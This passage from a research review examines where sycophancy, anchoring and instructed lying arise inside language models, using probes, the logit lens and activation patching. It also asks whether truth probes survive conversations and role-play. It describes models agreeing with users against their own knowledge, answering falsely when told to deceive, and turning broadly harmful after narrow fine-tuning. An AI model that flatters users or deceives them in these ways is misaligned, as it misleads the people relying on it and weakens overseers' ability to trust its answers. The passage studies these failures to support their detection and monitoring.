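input → hidden state → token scores

No step in such a chain can add information about the input, so the scores can hold at most as much as the hidden state, but they may hold just as much. Scores for only a few label words clearly lose much of the state. Scores for the full vocabulary may lose almost nothing, because the unembedding has far more rows than the state has dimensions and the state can usually be reconstructed from all the logits. The ten-point advantage over full-vocabulary centroids probably arises because distances between hidden states separate the classes better than distances between probabilities.

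The overlap between classes is better evidence of a loss. Cho and colleagues plotted the score distributions of two classes and measured the area the two curves shared. If the classes are equally common, half of this area is the lowest error rate that any decision rule based on those scores could reach. The overlap was much smaller for hidden calibration than for the label words' scores. In OPT-2.7B, the overlap for hidden calibration also shrank as the prompt included more examples, while the overlap for the label words' scores stayed high.

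Hidden calibration, like a probe refitted on biased prompts, learns from labeled data under the prompt it corrects, so its success shows only that a class can be recovered from the final state. Its centroids were also specific to their data: in OPT-2.7B, centroids from financial news did not help with tweets, or vice versa, although both tasks used the labels "positive", "neutral" and "negative".

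### Why outputs cannot locate the bias

A stable d' might seem to show that a prompt affected only the readout. It fits that account, but it fits an internal change equally well. Write the output log-odds for claim i as

mᵢ = tᵢ + r

where tᵢ is the model's internal truth score and r is a push from late components. A prompt that lowers r by 3 and a prompt that lowers every tᵢ by 3 produce the same mᵢ for every claim. The hit rate, the false-alarm rate, d', c and the model's stated probabilities are then all identical. As with cases A and B in the opening table, only the internal truth score differs.

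Steering experiments show that an internal change can look like a shift in the decision criterion. When Dong and colleagues added a vector to the activations of a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model, its criterion on the tool-use benchmark moved from +0.39 to −0.13, and its rate of tool calls rose from 37% to 55% of examples. Someone who saw only the answers could not have distinguished this from a change made at the output.

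Reversing the question so that "True" means the opposite narrows the possibilities a little. A fixed preference for the word "True" then biases the judgment in the opposite direction, while a uniform shift in the truth score biases it in the same direction as before. But late components also respond to the question's wording, so they could favor "True" under one wording and "False" under the other, which would again match the effect of an internal shift.

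A fall in d' is also ambiguous. The model may have lost the information, or its answer may no longer use it, as with the negated statements that probes separated perfectly. Only internal measurements can distinguish these cases, and a probe's AUROC alone cannot detect a uniform shift in its scores, because AUROC depends only on how the claims are ranked. The test has to use a frozen probe and check both whether its average score moves and whether it still ranks the claims correctly.

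## When a prompt suggests a wrong answer, does the right one form first?

Sycophancy is convenient to study with internal measurements because the prompt contains the wrong answer. An experimenter can choose questions that a model answers correctly under a neutral prompt, add a user's wrong opinion, and track both answers across the layers. If the opinion overrides a right answer that has already formed, the right answer should be ahead at some layer and then fall behind the suggested one. If the opinion prevents the right answer from forming, the suggested answer should be ahead as soon as any answer appears. A monitor could read the right answer from an intermediate layer in the first case, but in the second it could find at most the information from which the model could have worked it out.

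### Where the two answers separate

Wang and colleagues put the opinion before the question and followed Llama 3.1 8B's preference with the logit lens. Their decision score rescales the lens's four option scores at each layer, so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1:

DS(x) = (l_x − l_min) / (l_max − l_min)

Here l_x is the score of option x. In the first ten layers, neither the right answer nor the user's suggested answer had a clear advantage, with or without the opinion in the prompt. At layers 16 to 19 of 32, the right answer pulled ahead under the neutral prompt and the suggested answer did so under the opinion prompt.

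Under the opinion prompt, the right answer never gains a strong lead, which fits prevention. The study's title, *When Truth Is Overridden*, suggests that the right answer leads first, but "overridden" fits only in the loose sense that the opinion keeps the model from giving an answer it would otherwise have given. The curves are averages, though, so they could hide a short lead on some questions. The decision score also stretches even tiny differences to the full range from 0 to 1.

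Wang and colleagues describe a second stage, in which the internal state itself diverges. They measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence (how much one probability distribution differs from another) between the lens's output distributions with and without the opinion. The divergence stayed near zero through the early and middle layers and rose sharply only near the end. This rise need not mark a separate stage. The lens's distributions are flatter in early layers, so the same disagreement about the answer produces a larger divergence once they sharpen.

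The patching results do not show where the shift begins either. Wang and colleagues place the peak of the divergence near layer 23 in one passage and at layer 32 in another, and they patched layer 32, the last one. Copying that layer's activation from the neutral run into the opinion run reduced sycophancy by 36%, and the reverse swap raised it to 47%. The answer is almost finished by the last layer, so a swap there would change it no matter where the opinion first took effect.

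### The opinion arrives before the answer

Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, patched every layer instead. They studied three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on multiple-choice science questions. They kept only questions that a model answered correctly at first but answered differently after a user gave an opinion. To test the model's knowledge, they also swapped the letters or the texts of two options, and kept a question only if the model chose the right answer under its new letter.

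The exchange of letters also served as a control. Suppose the right answer, helium, moves from D to B. The model's output changes from D to B, just as it would if a user had wrongly suggested B, but no opinion is involved. At each layer, Chen and colleagues copied the last position's state from the neutral run into the changed run and measured how much of the original answer returned:

recovery = (Δ_patched − Δ_changed) / (Δ_neutral − Δ_changed)

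Δ is the logit of the original letter minus that of the new one. If Δ is +4 in the neutral run, −2 in the changed run and +1 after the patch, recovery is 3/6, or 0.5.

In Llama-3.1-8B, with layers numbered from 0, patching the letter-swapped run had almost no effect before layer 17 and a large effect from there on, so the last position receives its answer at about layer 17. When the prompt included a user's opinion, patching began to help at around layer 12. For about five layers, the last position already contained something that would change the answer, although the logit lens still showed roughly equal probabilities for all four options. When an answer did appear, it was the suggested one.

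Chen and colleagues trace these two steps to different attention heads. A small set of early "opinion heads" affected the answer only when the prompt contained an opinion. Probes could read the suggested answer from these heads' outputs but had little success with the right one. From layer 17 on, "answer retrieval heads" affected the answer in both comparisons, and their outputs encoded whichever answer the model went on to give. Switching off a few opinion heads removed most of the sycophancy and barely changed accuracy on neutral prompts. In Mistral 7B and Gemma-2-9B, the opinion signal was spread over more heads.

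These results favor prevention, at least at the position where the answer forms. The opinion is present before the model retrieves an answer and changes which answer it retrieves.

The opinion heads do more than copy an answer letter, whereas the false induction heads were thought to copy labels. Eight of the ten strongest heads were the same when the questions had no answer options, when the user objected only after a correct first reply, or when the user described the answer without naming it, for instance by calling hydrogen "the lightest and most abundant element".

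A bare "Are you sure?" works differently. Only four of the ten strongest heads were the same, and several of the others encoded the model's original, correct answer after the user's challenge. Chen and colleagues infer that these heads suppress that answer. The right answer clearly comes first here, but the model has already written it into the conversation, so the result shows how a model abandons a stated answer, not whether an unstated one forms inside it.

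### The right answer may remain at another position

A model that fails to retrieve the right answer at the last position might still be able to identify it elsewhere, for example at the tokens of the answer options. In *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026) examined those tokens in four families of open models. They placed a persuasive passage for a wrong answer before the options and compared its effect with that of a neutral sentence.

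A few attention heads in the middle layers accounted for most of the effect. In Llama-3, the most important was head 24 of layer 17, where Chen and colleagues found that retrieval begins. Its outputs fall into four clusters, one per option. When persuasion succeeds, the output jumps from the cluster for the right option to the one for the suggested option, without a gradual loss of confidence.

The head copies whichever option it attends to. Sun and colleagues showed this by restoring only its attention pattern from the neutral run, which raised the probability of the right answer by 42 percentage points on average. Restoring its whole output raised it by 47 points. A single feature of the option tokens largely determines where the head attends, and earlier heads adjust that feature in response to keywords in the passage.

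The right and suggested options remain distinguishable in the head's input, where linear probes separated their tokens on new questions. However, the passage also endorses the suggested option, so the probes could be detecting the endorsement rather than the falsehood.

Sun and colleagues provide better evidence by training a small correction to the heads that adjusts how strongly each token attracts their attention. It raised accuracy under persuasion by 12 to 41 points on new questions. Even if the correction only steered the model away from the endorsed option, three options would remain, and the model must still have information that favors the right one to choose it. However, a correction that worked only this way would reduce accuracy whenever a passage argued for the right answer.

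The order of the prompt matters because each position in these models can attend only to itself and to earlier positions. If the opinion comes after the question and its options, it cannot change their internal states, so any information those states contain about the right answer is the same as under a neutral prompt. The opinion can affect only the positions that come after the question and options.

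*Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (2026) reports that moving an authority's wrong claim from the start of the prompt to the end increased sycophancy in all five models tested. The increase was 2.6 points in Llama-3.0-8B and up to 9.9 points in the other models. Sycophancy therefore does not depend on damage to the model's representation of the question or its options.

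### Does an expert's hint erase the right answer?

The strongest case for an override comes from *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* (Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen, 2026), which tested three models on medical exam questions. A hint placed after the options attributed a wrong answer to someone with a stated level of training. On questions the models had answered correctly without a hint, a board-certified physician's endorsement reduced accuracy to 15% in Llama-3.1-8B, 29% in Qwen3-8B and 34% in Gemma-2-9B. The same hint attributed to a first-year medical student had almost no effect.

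Wang and colleagues had found that a user's claimed expertise changed sycophancy by at most 4.4 points. Joswin and colleagues point to several differences in design. Their speakers had recognized medical roles that matched the subject, while the earlier study paired descriptions of competence with subjects at random, so a novice in statistics might comment on quantum computing. Users in the earlier study also stated their own expertise. That last difference probably doesn't explain why authority had a stronger effect in the later study, because Wang and colleagues found that first-person opinions produced more sycophancy than third-person ones, by 13.6 points on average.

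Joswin and colleagues then trained probes on neutral runs to read the correct letter from the model's internal state, and tested them on runs with the physician's hint. On questions where Gemma-2-9B changed its answer, the probes' accuracy fell from above 0.9 to about 0.05 after layer 28, below the 0.25 expected from guessing. On questions where the model resisted the hint, the probes stayed almost perfectly accurate. A nonlinear probe failed in the same way as a linear one, and the researchers conclude that the hint erases the right answer from the internal state.

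The fall is real, but "erased" is too strong. On these questions the right letter was also the model's answer in the neutral run, so the probes may have tracked the answer the model was about to give, as the frozen probe may have done in the social-pressure experiment. That would also explain why they kept working on questions where the model resisted the hint. A nonlinear probe has the same problem, since both kinds learned from the same neutral runs. A probe fitted on hinted runs could show whether the right letter was still recoverable in some other form. Because the hint came last, it could only have erased the right letter at the positions after it.

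If the probes could read the right letter in Gemma until layer 28, the right answer formed first in that model. It had little chance to do so in Llama-3.1-8B. Joswin and colleagues found that the hinted answer led continuously from layer 17, the same layer where Chen and colleagues found that the last position first receives an answer. Chen and colleagues report a similar order of events in Gemma-2-9B, so the two studies may disagree about that model, although their prompts and questions differed.

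A further experiment tested whether the effect of authority could be transferred. For each question, Joswin and colleagues subtracted the neutral state from the hinted state at the layer where the hinted answer took over, then added the difference to the neutral run. This is activation patching in another form:

h_neutral + (h_hinted − h_neutral) = h_hinted

The patch changed 63% to 82% of the answers, depending on the model. For the rest, the last position's state at that layer was not enough to change the answer, and later layers presumably drew on the hint again.

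Adding the *average* difference over all questions changed no more answers than adding a random vector. Joswin and colleagues take this to mean that the model has no general "trust this person" direction. But the hints named different letters on different questions, so the letter-specific parts would largely cancel in the average. Averaging separately for each hinted letter would be a fairer test.

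### A signal that the user is wrong

Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, argues for a version of the override account in twelve models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, in which a model detects the user's error but later components still produce agreement. Detecting the error requires less than forming the right answer, because a model can detect that a claim is wrong without having a better one.

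Pandey compared two tasks with different factual content. In one, a user proposed an answer and asked, "Am I correct?" In the other, the model judged whether an isolated statement was true or false. For each attention head, Pandey calculated the average output for wrong claims and for right ones, and measured the head's importance by the length of the difference between the two averages. In Gemma-2-2B, 13 of the 15 most important heads were the same in both tasks. Across the twelve models, the shared fraction ranged from 40% to 87%, with a median of 67%.

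Interventions show that models use this distinction when they resist a user. Pandey took the direction that separates wrong opinions from right ones and removed it from the residual stream. Gemma-2-27B's agreement with wrong users then rose from 10.5% to 100%, and Llama-3.3-70B's rose by 27 points. In Gemma-2-2B, silencing the 13 shared heads raised sycophancy from 28% to 81%, while accuracy on isolated statements went from 69% to 70%.

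Pandey concludes that these heads control deference and not knowledge. The unchanged accuracy also makes it hard to say that the model detects errors in these heads, since it can evidently judge statements without them. Information about the error seems to arise earlier. In Gemma-2-2B, the top shared heads attend to much the same punctuation and template tokens whether the user is right or wrong, so the representations at those tokens must already differ.

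The effect of silencing the heads varies across models. In Qwen3-8B, which initially agreed with every wrong user, silencing the shared heads *lowered* sycophancy by 61 points. If the heads only carried a warning that helped the model resist, silencing them should not have made it resist more. Qwen's accuracy on isolated statements stayed at 50%, but this is not evidence that its knowledge was unharmed, because guessing would score the same on a balanced set. In the two 70-billion-parameter Llama models, replacing the shared heads' outputs with their averages had no clear effect on sycophancy, perhaps because other heads compensated.

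The evidence also does not establish that models register the error *while* agreeing with the user. The head comparison averages over all prompts with a wrong opinion, and Gemma-2-2B resisted the user on 72% of them, so the average signal could come mostly from those cases.

Pandey's layer-by-layer analysis of three models does separate the two kinds of case. Using the logit lens, it subtracts the average score on prompts where the model agreed from the average on prompts where it resisted. The table shows this gap at the layer where it is largest and at the end of the network.

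| Model | Largest gap | Final gap | Excess of the largest over the final gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 20.12 (layer 19 of 26) | 8.87 | 127% |
| Mistral-7B | 6.60 (layer 30 of 32) | 3.49 | 89% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 1.86 (layer 80 of 80) | 1.86 | 0% |

Pandey reads the peaks in the two smaller models as a sign that the state first moves towards the right answer and that late layers then override it. But the gap is the difference between the average score on prompts where the model resisted and the average on prompts where it gave in, so it doesn't show which answer was ahead when the model gave in. A gap of 20 could mean that the averages were +25 and +5, which would fit an override. It could also mean that they were +15 and −5, in which case the right answer was behind, on average, when the model gave in. Publishing the two averages separately would show which is the case.

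The 70-billion-parameter model has no late decline, so a distinct late override is not a general feature of sycophancy, even if one occurs in Gemma-2-2B. Pandey attributes the change to scale and suggests that larger models spread the override over many layers. But with only one model from each of three families, the effect of size cannot be separated from the effects of architecture and training. In Mistral, the decline is also confined to the last two layers, far from the mid-network separation in Llama-3.1-8B.

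A model's behavior can improve without a change in the internal distinction. The sycophancy rate fell from 39% in Llama-3.1-70B to 3.5% in its retrained successor, Llama-3.3-70B. The two tasks still shared 51 of their 72 most important heads in the newer model, compared with 57 in the older one.

### A single matrix, and more than one kind of sycophancy

Most researchers here look for attention heads, but *Belief Without Justification*, Noël's paper for ICML 2026, traces sycophancy to one feed-forward weight matrix per model. It uses singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into pairs of input and output directions and ranks them by how strongly the matrix amplifies them. In ten of eleven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, weakening the top-ranked directions lowered sycophancy by 31 to 77 percentage points. Strengthening them raised it by 18 points on otherwise neutral prompts.

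This need not conflict with the findings about attention heads. Only the heads can move the user's opinion from elsewhere in the prompt to a given position. A feed-forward layer can act on what they have brought there, or prepare what they will read next. The matrix may therefore control how strongly a model responds to an opinion without being where the opinion enters. The exception was Mistral-7B-v0.3, where compliance was spread over many directions and the edit failed, as Noël had predicted from the model's weights. Chen and colleagues also found a more widely distributed opinion signal in that model.

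Agreement on matters of fact and agreement on matters of taste may not share a mechanism. Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected conversations in which a model either kept or gave up its position after a user pushed back. In some, the user had made a false claim. In others, the user held a strong opinion and the model had first stayed neutral. A probe trained on one kind was then tested on the other:

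| Model | Trained and tested on factual cases | Trained on factual, tested on opinion | Trained and tested on opinion cases | Trained on opinion, tested on factual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The scores are AUROCs, so 0.5 is chance. The two kinds of sycophancy look very similar in Gemma but largely separate in Llama. Steering showed the same pattern, as the vectors that increase each kind had a cosine similarity of +0.84 in Gemma and −0.11 in Llama. Steering Llama with both vectors, each at its own strength, reduced opinion sycophancy to 7%, compared with 14% for a single combined vector.

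Baez and colleagues took their activations from the end of the finished reply. By then the model had already agreed or refused, so the probes cannot show whether a different answer formed first. Pandey's comparison, which comes from the prompt itself, supports a similar conclusion. Agreement on contested claims used many of the same heads as factual sycophancy, but the heads' outputs in the two cases were nearly perpendicular. We should not expect a truth probe to detect every kind of agreement, because a question of taste may have no right answer to override.

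### Numeric anchors

Unlike an opinion, an anchor isn't presented as the answer. Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025) tested two forms of anchor in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*. In the first, the model must say, for example, whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords, and then give its own estimate. In the second, an irrelevant number precedes the question.

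For the two-step questions, they measured the pull with an index that psychologists use for people:

anchor index = |median estimate after the high anchor − median estimate after the low anchor| / |high anchor − low anchor|

If anchors of 500 and 2,500 led to median estimates of 900 and 1,700, the index would be (1,700 − 900)/(2,500 − 500) = 0.4. Huang and colleagues counted a question as anchored if the index exceeded 0.4 and the difference was statistically significant. Under a similar rule for irrelevant numbers, 22% to 61% of questions were anchored, depending on the model.

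The researchers patched activations at individual tokens in Llama-3.1-8B to find where the anchor acts. Activations at the anchor and at the words "higher" and "lower" affected the estimate only before the middle layers, and the researchers describe anchoring as shallow. But the tracing covered only ten questions, and it measured when information leaves the anchor's own tokens. Once an attention head has copied the number to a later position, patching the original token no longer makes much difference, even if the copy affects the answer many layers later.

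Owusu and colleagues followed connections between components, which reduces this problem. They turned 100 estimation questions into multiple-choice items that included the anchor among nine options, and measured how far the anchor closed the gap between the right option's logit and its own:

Δm = [logit(right) − logit(anchor)] with the anchor − the same difference without it

They then scored each connection by its estimated contribution to this change. Sets of connections reproduced the effect better than sets of whole components. In Llama-3.1-8B, the important connections started mostly in early layers, with a sharp drop after the middle, which fits the earlier study. In Qwen2.5-7B, they started mainly in the middle and late layers, so anchoring is not shallow in every model.

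High and low anchors act through largely the same connections. About two thirds of the top 5% were shared, and connections selected with one kind of anchor worked almost as well for the other. Connections transferred less reliably between a base model and its instruction-tuned version. For low anchors in the base Qwen2.5-7B, the top 5% of connections recovered 92% of the effect when selected using the base model itself, but only 29% when selected using the tuned version.

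The table sets side by side five measurements from Llama-3.1-8B, which allow a rough comparison of where anchors and opinions act.

| Study | Prompt | Measurement | Layers (of 32) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Opinion before the question | Logit lens | Answers separate at 16–19 |
| Chen and colleagues | User's opinion | Patching the last position | Opinion from about 12, answer from 17 |
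| Joswin and colleagues | Physician's hint after the options | Logit lens | Hinted answer leads from 17 |
| Huang and colleagues | Numeric anchor | Patching the anchor's tokens | Before the middle |
| Owusu and colleagues | Numeric anchor | Starting layer of important connections | Mostly early, few after the middle |

Anchors appear to act earlier than opinions in this model, but the anchoring studies measured where information starts, while the opinion studies measured when it reaches the position that produces the answer. A connection that starts in layer 5 may end in layer 17. Applying Chen and colleagues' layer-by-layer patch to anchored prompts would give a direct comparison. It would also help to know whether the right number leads at any layer before the anchor shifts the answer, which neither anchoring study measured.

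### When the bias enters through written reasoning

These experiments examine a single step, in which the model reads a prompt and produces an answer. Many models now write out their reasoning first, and each sentence becomes part of the input for the next. The right answer can then form, or fail to form, in the written reasoning.

Joswin and colleagues asked their three models to reason step by step about the medical questions. In one case, Gemma-2-9B had to predict the urine values of a patient with untreated diabetes. It correctly diagnosed ketoacidosis and derived a low bicarbonate level both with and without a physician's wrong hint. But with the hint, it then chose an option that listed bicarbonate as raised, so the hint overrode a correct conclusion the model had already written out.

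In another case, the reasoning itself changed. Given a question about a newborn whose diapers smelled of caramel, Qwen3-8B identified maple syrup urine disease without a hint and chose thiamine, the correct treatment. When the prompt said a physician endorsed tetrahydrobiopterin, the model wrote that the smell suggested phenylketonuria, for which that treatment makes sense, and its final choice followed from that reasoning. Llama-3.1-8B's reasoning changed more subtly on a question about study design. It stopped mentioning the word "prevalence", which had led it to the right answer, and based its argument on the records being old.

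Joswin and colleagues chose these cases as illustrations and give no figures for how common each kind is, but the cases show why the remedy depends on where the bias arises. In the diabetes case, a correction at the last step could restore the answer that the reasoning supports. The same correction would not help in the newborn's case, because the false premise appears several sentences earlier and the answer is consistent with it.

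Written reasoning can also weaken a bias. Huang and colleagues tested two reasoning models, which were anchored on 22% and 25% of questions. These were the lowest rates in their comparison, though GPT-4o's was only slightly higher at 27%. Asking Llama-3.1-8B to set out a standard for judging the question before it answered reduced its rate from 35% to 25%. The same request did not improve Qwen2.5-7B's overall rate, and its rate on questions with irrelevant numbers rose from 35% to 50%.

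DeepSeek-R1's reasoning mentioned the anchor more often on questions where the anchor had shifted its estimates. Repeating the number may strengthen its effect, or a model already leaning towards the number may be more likely to mention it. Two tests would help distinguish these explanations: deleting the mention partway through and letting the model continue, and measuring the model's internal state after each sentence as well as after each layer.

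## When does the internal truth representation itself change?

A user's wrong opinion can keep a model from retrieving the right answer without changing how the model represents the question. A conversation can apparently change the representation itself. The strongest evidence comes from Lampinen and colleagues, whose probe still worked when the model was instructed to answer falsely, but a conversation reversed its readings.

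### The factuality direction in Gemma 3

Lampinen and colleagues worked mainly with the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 27B. They wrote yes/no questions with an equal number of "Yes" and "No" answers, and gave the model each question twice, once with each answer filled in. They recorded the residual stream while the model processed the word "Yes" or "No", then fitted a logistic regression to separate factual answers from non-factual ones. The probe therefore scores both answers, regardless of which one the model would have given.

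Their main measure is a margin between the two:

margin = Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)]

Here φ is the probe's log-odds that an answer is factual, a⁺ is the factual answer to question q, and a⁻ is the other answer. If the factual answer scores +2 and the other −3, the question adds 5 to the margin. If a conversation changes the scores to −1 and +1, the question adds −2. Lowering both scores equally doesn't affect the margin, so a negative value means the factual answer now scores below the other along the probe's direction.

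Lampinen and colleagues trained the first version of the probe on questions with no preceding conversation. They then put a short dialogue before new science questions. In the dialogue, the user announced that it was "opposite day", and the model gave absurd answers to two questions, such as that the largest American companies are all based in Antarctica. By the end of the dialogue, the margin was negative. Gemma's own accuracy on general factual questions fell from 99.0% to 11.8%. A direction fitted to ethical questions also reversed.

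As in Jayabahu's secret-bit game, this reversal may simply mean that the probe learned the expected answer instead of the true one. Lampinen and colleagues therefore added opposite-day versions of the questions, labeled with their real answers, to the training data and refitted the probe. A probe that tracked only the expected answer would now fail on many of its training examples.

The researchers applied the refitted probe to two longer conversations. One was part of a previously published exchange with a language model about whether the model is conscious. In the other, the model explains the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. Gemma had written neither, but the researchers replayed both as if it had. The margin for generic questions stayed roughly the same, while the margin for questions about the conversation's topic became negative. Gemma's own answers changed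 in much the same way (see the table of its accuracy).

| Questions | No conversation | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakra conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not tested | 0% |

The reversal appears as soon as the probe can decode factuality. The paper places this about a third of the way through the network, and its layer-by-layer curves show it at layers 24 to 26 of 62. The order of the question sets then stays the same through the last layer. If a late component had overridden an intact representation, the factual answers should have scored higher than the nonfactual ones in the middle layers and lower later, but they never scored higher along the probe's direction.

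Some of the stability of the generic facts comes from selection, because Lampinen and colleagues chose the probe's layer partly by how well it classified generic questions inside these same conversations. This selection cannot explain why the other questions reversed. The labels are also a concern, because whether a language model has subjective experience is disputed, and a conversation about it might reasonably change the answer. The researchers included the chakra questions because they are less open to this objection.

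### Would a better probe have held?

Opposite day separates truth from the expected answer only through a rule that reverses everything. The chakra conversation has no such rule, and its expected answers follow from a position the model has already taken. A probe could therefore track truth under opposite day but track agreement with that position, instead of truth, in the chakra conversation.

Von Klinski and colleagues built a probe that makes this a real possibility. Its training data, like that of the refitted probe, included prompts that demanded false answers. When the probe had to separate true from false answers that both followed a prompt to play a character with false beliefs, its AUROC was 0.976 on Llama 3.3 70B. It was at least 0.900 on all three of their models, including Gemma 3 27B. So in Gemma, where one factuality direction reversed, another still separated true from false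 answers while the model played a character who denied the facts.

The two experiments differ in several ways. Von Klinski and colleagues used a brief character prompt and a single question, and they name long conversations as an open problem. They asked about settled facts and read the activations at the end of a full sentence, whereas Lampinen and colleagues read them at a bare "Yes" or "No". An obvious next step would be to run the newer probe on the chakra conversation. If it still ranked the answers correctly, the reversal would apply to one direction, not to everything Gemma represents. If it also failed, the result would be harder to interpret, because another probe might still succeed.

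### How much should a premise move the score?

Prompts often contain evidence, so a good truth score should sometimes change in response to them. Schouten and colleagues therefore worked out which changes are appropriate and which are errors. One of their examples is a school science question about when New York has its shortest days. The premises are that New York is in the northern hemisphere and that December falls in its winter. Together they support the hypothesis "December" and contradict the hypothesis "June".

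The premise effect is the change that the premises cause in the probability the probe assigns to a hypothesis:

PE = p(h; q⁺) − p(h)

For the logistic probe on Llama-2-7B that Schouten and colleagues had fitted without premises, the average premise effect on supported hypotheses was 0.28. Four error scores express unwanted behavior as multiples of this effect:

- E1 is the size of the change when random characters replace the premises.
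- E2 is the size of the change when the premises are unrelated to the question.
- E3 is the change in the same direction as PE when the prompt calls the premises incorrect.
- E4 is the size of the difference between calling the premises correct and calling them incorrect.

If a string of random letters raised the probe's reading for the "December" hypothesis from 0.50 to 0.64, E1 would be 0.14/0.28, or 0.5. The reported values, 1.04 for E1 and 0.90 for E2, are the basis for the earlier finding that irrelevant text moves this probe about as far as real evidence does. Both scores ignore direction, so they show that the reading is unstable, but not that irrelevant text tends to raise it.

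E3 and E4 correspond to opposite policies, so no model can avoid both errors. A model that accepts the prompt's label should stop supporting "December" once the prompt calls the premises incorrect, which makes E3 zero and E4 at least 1. A model that relies on its own knowledge of geography should ignore the label, which makes E4 zero and E3 equal to 1. The probe's readings gave 0.21 for E3 and 1.36 for E4, which is closer to accepting the label. The instruction-tuned version of another model, OLMo-7B, leaned further that way in its later layers than the base version did. Schouten and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning makes a model more likely to represent earlier assertions as true, even when they conflict with its own assessment. If Gemma has the same tendency, that would help explain why a transcript it didn't write could change its factuality readings.

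The model also seems to use the truth direction when it makes inferences. In Llama-2-13B, Schouten and colleagues moved the premises' activations towards "false" in layers 8 to 14 and measured the hypothesis's score. Supported hypotheses became less probable, by at most about ten percentage points, and contradicted ones became more probable. Simply copying the added vector could not have moved the two in opposite directions, so the model must have combined the premise's position along the truth direction with its logical relation to the hypothesis. The effect was partial, and it was smaller for the direction from logistic regression than for two of the alternatives.

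Adarsh and colleagues found a larger difference between relevant and irrelevant text, with relevant passages generally changing the truth direction more than random or unrelated ones did. This difference appeared mostly in the direction's angle for larger models and in the distance between representations of true and false statements for smaller ones. Context also tended to increase that distance, as it did on seven of eight datasets in the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B. A prompt can thus rotate the truth direction and strengthen the signal at the same time, in which case a frozen probe might lose accuracy while a refitted one gained it.

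### An instruction to lie

*When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) told models to be dishonest and to judge each statement incorrectly. On simple affirmative statements, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy dropped from 97% under a neutral instruction to 10% under the deceptive one. The drop was smaller for Mistral-7B, from 96% to 92%, and for the much larger Llama-3.1-70B, from 98% to 60%.

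To see where the instruction acts, the researchers used sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express an activation as a few active features out of many thousands. They averaged the features over a dataset for each instruction and compared the averages. In Llama-3.1-8B, the averages for the honest and dishonest instructions diverged sharply around layers 10 to 15, while those for the honest and neutral instructions nearly matched each other throughout.

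This shift may not involve truth. Each average covers both true and false statements, so it would not have moved if the dishonest instruction had exactly swapped the activations for the two. The averages would also differ if the activations merely encoded the presence of the word "dishonest". The comparison therefore shows that the instruction has a large effect on the activations by these layers, but not how it affects the distinction between true and false.

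The researchers used linear probes to make that distinction. They argue that one boundary in the middle layers predicts the instructed answer under all three instructions, that the factual signal therefore survives, and that later layers produce the false answer by selecting the opposite word. Their experiment cannot support this because they trained separate probes for each layer and each instruction, always to predict the instructed answer. Neither the main experiments nor the appendices apply a probe trained on neutral prompts to the dishonest ones, so nothing shows that the boundary is the same across instructions.

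Each statement's truth value can still be recovered trivially by reading off the planned lie and reversing it, but this would work equally well in a model that represented only what it was about to say. The success of the probes in the middle layers also fits poorly with the idea that the model switches its answer only in the late layers, since the lie may already be present in the middle layers.

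Jayabahu's experiments come closer to the missing test. In Llama-3.1-8B, a frozen probe fitted to honest conversations under one wording still ranked the true bit correctly under other wordings that instructed the model to lie to rivals. Jayabahu also fitted linear probes on both allies and rivals. The planned answer equals the truth with an ally and is the opposite with a rival, so a linear probe with access only to the planned answer and the listener's role could not get both cases right. Yet in Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-14B, under instructions to deceive, these probes reached an AUROC of 1.000 at the final layer, where probes fitted on allies alone scored 0.015 and 0.019. The activations must therefore have contained something about the truth beyond the planned answer.

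The prompt in that game states the bit, so the probe may have found a stored copy. When Gemma-2-9B had to work out the bit by comparing two numbers, the mixed probe stayed at chance up to layer 16 and reached 1.000 in deeper layers, so it probably was not reading a copied token. But the model lied less reliably in this version, deceiving rivals only 55% of the time in a repeat run. Facts probably do survive an instruction to lie in simple tasks, but the support for this comes from Jayabahu's comparison, not from the separately trained probes.

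### Historical characters

Historical characters make it easier to separate what a speaker would say from what is true, because historians know roughly what people of a period believed. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) gave Llama 3.3 70B ten historical identities, such as Charles Darwin and Marie Curie, and five generic ones, such as an Athenian chronicler. For each identity, they wrote 120 false statements that the character would have believed, for example that an invisible "ether" carries light. They compared these with false statements on similar topics that the character would have rejected.

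With only a system prompt, the model answered every question about its name, birthplace and occupation in character. The truth probe's scores changed much less. For all fifteen characters, the prompt raised the scores of period beliefs relative to matched falsehoods, but the two groups stayed close together and the period beliefs did not cross into the region of true statements.

Training gave more varied results. One method fine-tuned the model on 300 answers in the character's voice. Another, Open Character Training, trained the model to prefer responses that fit a written account of the character's worldview, and then trained it on self-descriptions in that role. For comparison, the researchers also produced emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrow harmful material, here bad medical advice, makes a model harmful in general. They rescaled the probe so that false statements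 averaged 0 and true ones 1. They also tested whether the model stood by a false claim when a user objected, and whether it used the claim to answer a further question.

| Training of Llama 3.3 70B | Rise in truth score | Defends the claim | Reasons from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in character | +0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | +0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

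The statements in the first two rows concern outdated beliefs, while those in the last concern historical atrocities, such as claims that deny them or excuse those responsible. The misaligned model's truth scores rose sharply even though it gave harmful answers to only 6% of open-ended questions. The scores of a character model trained on the same number of examples changed less, so a larger training budget does not explain the rise.

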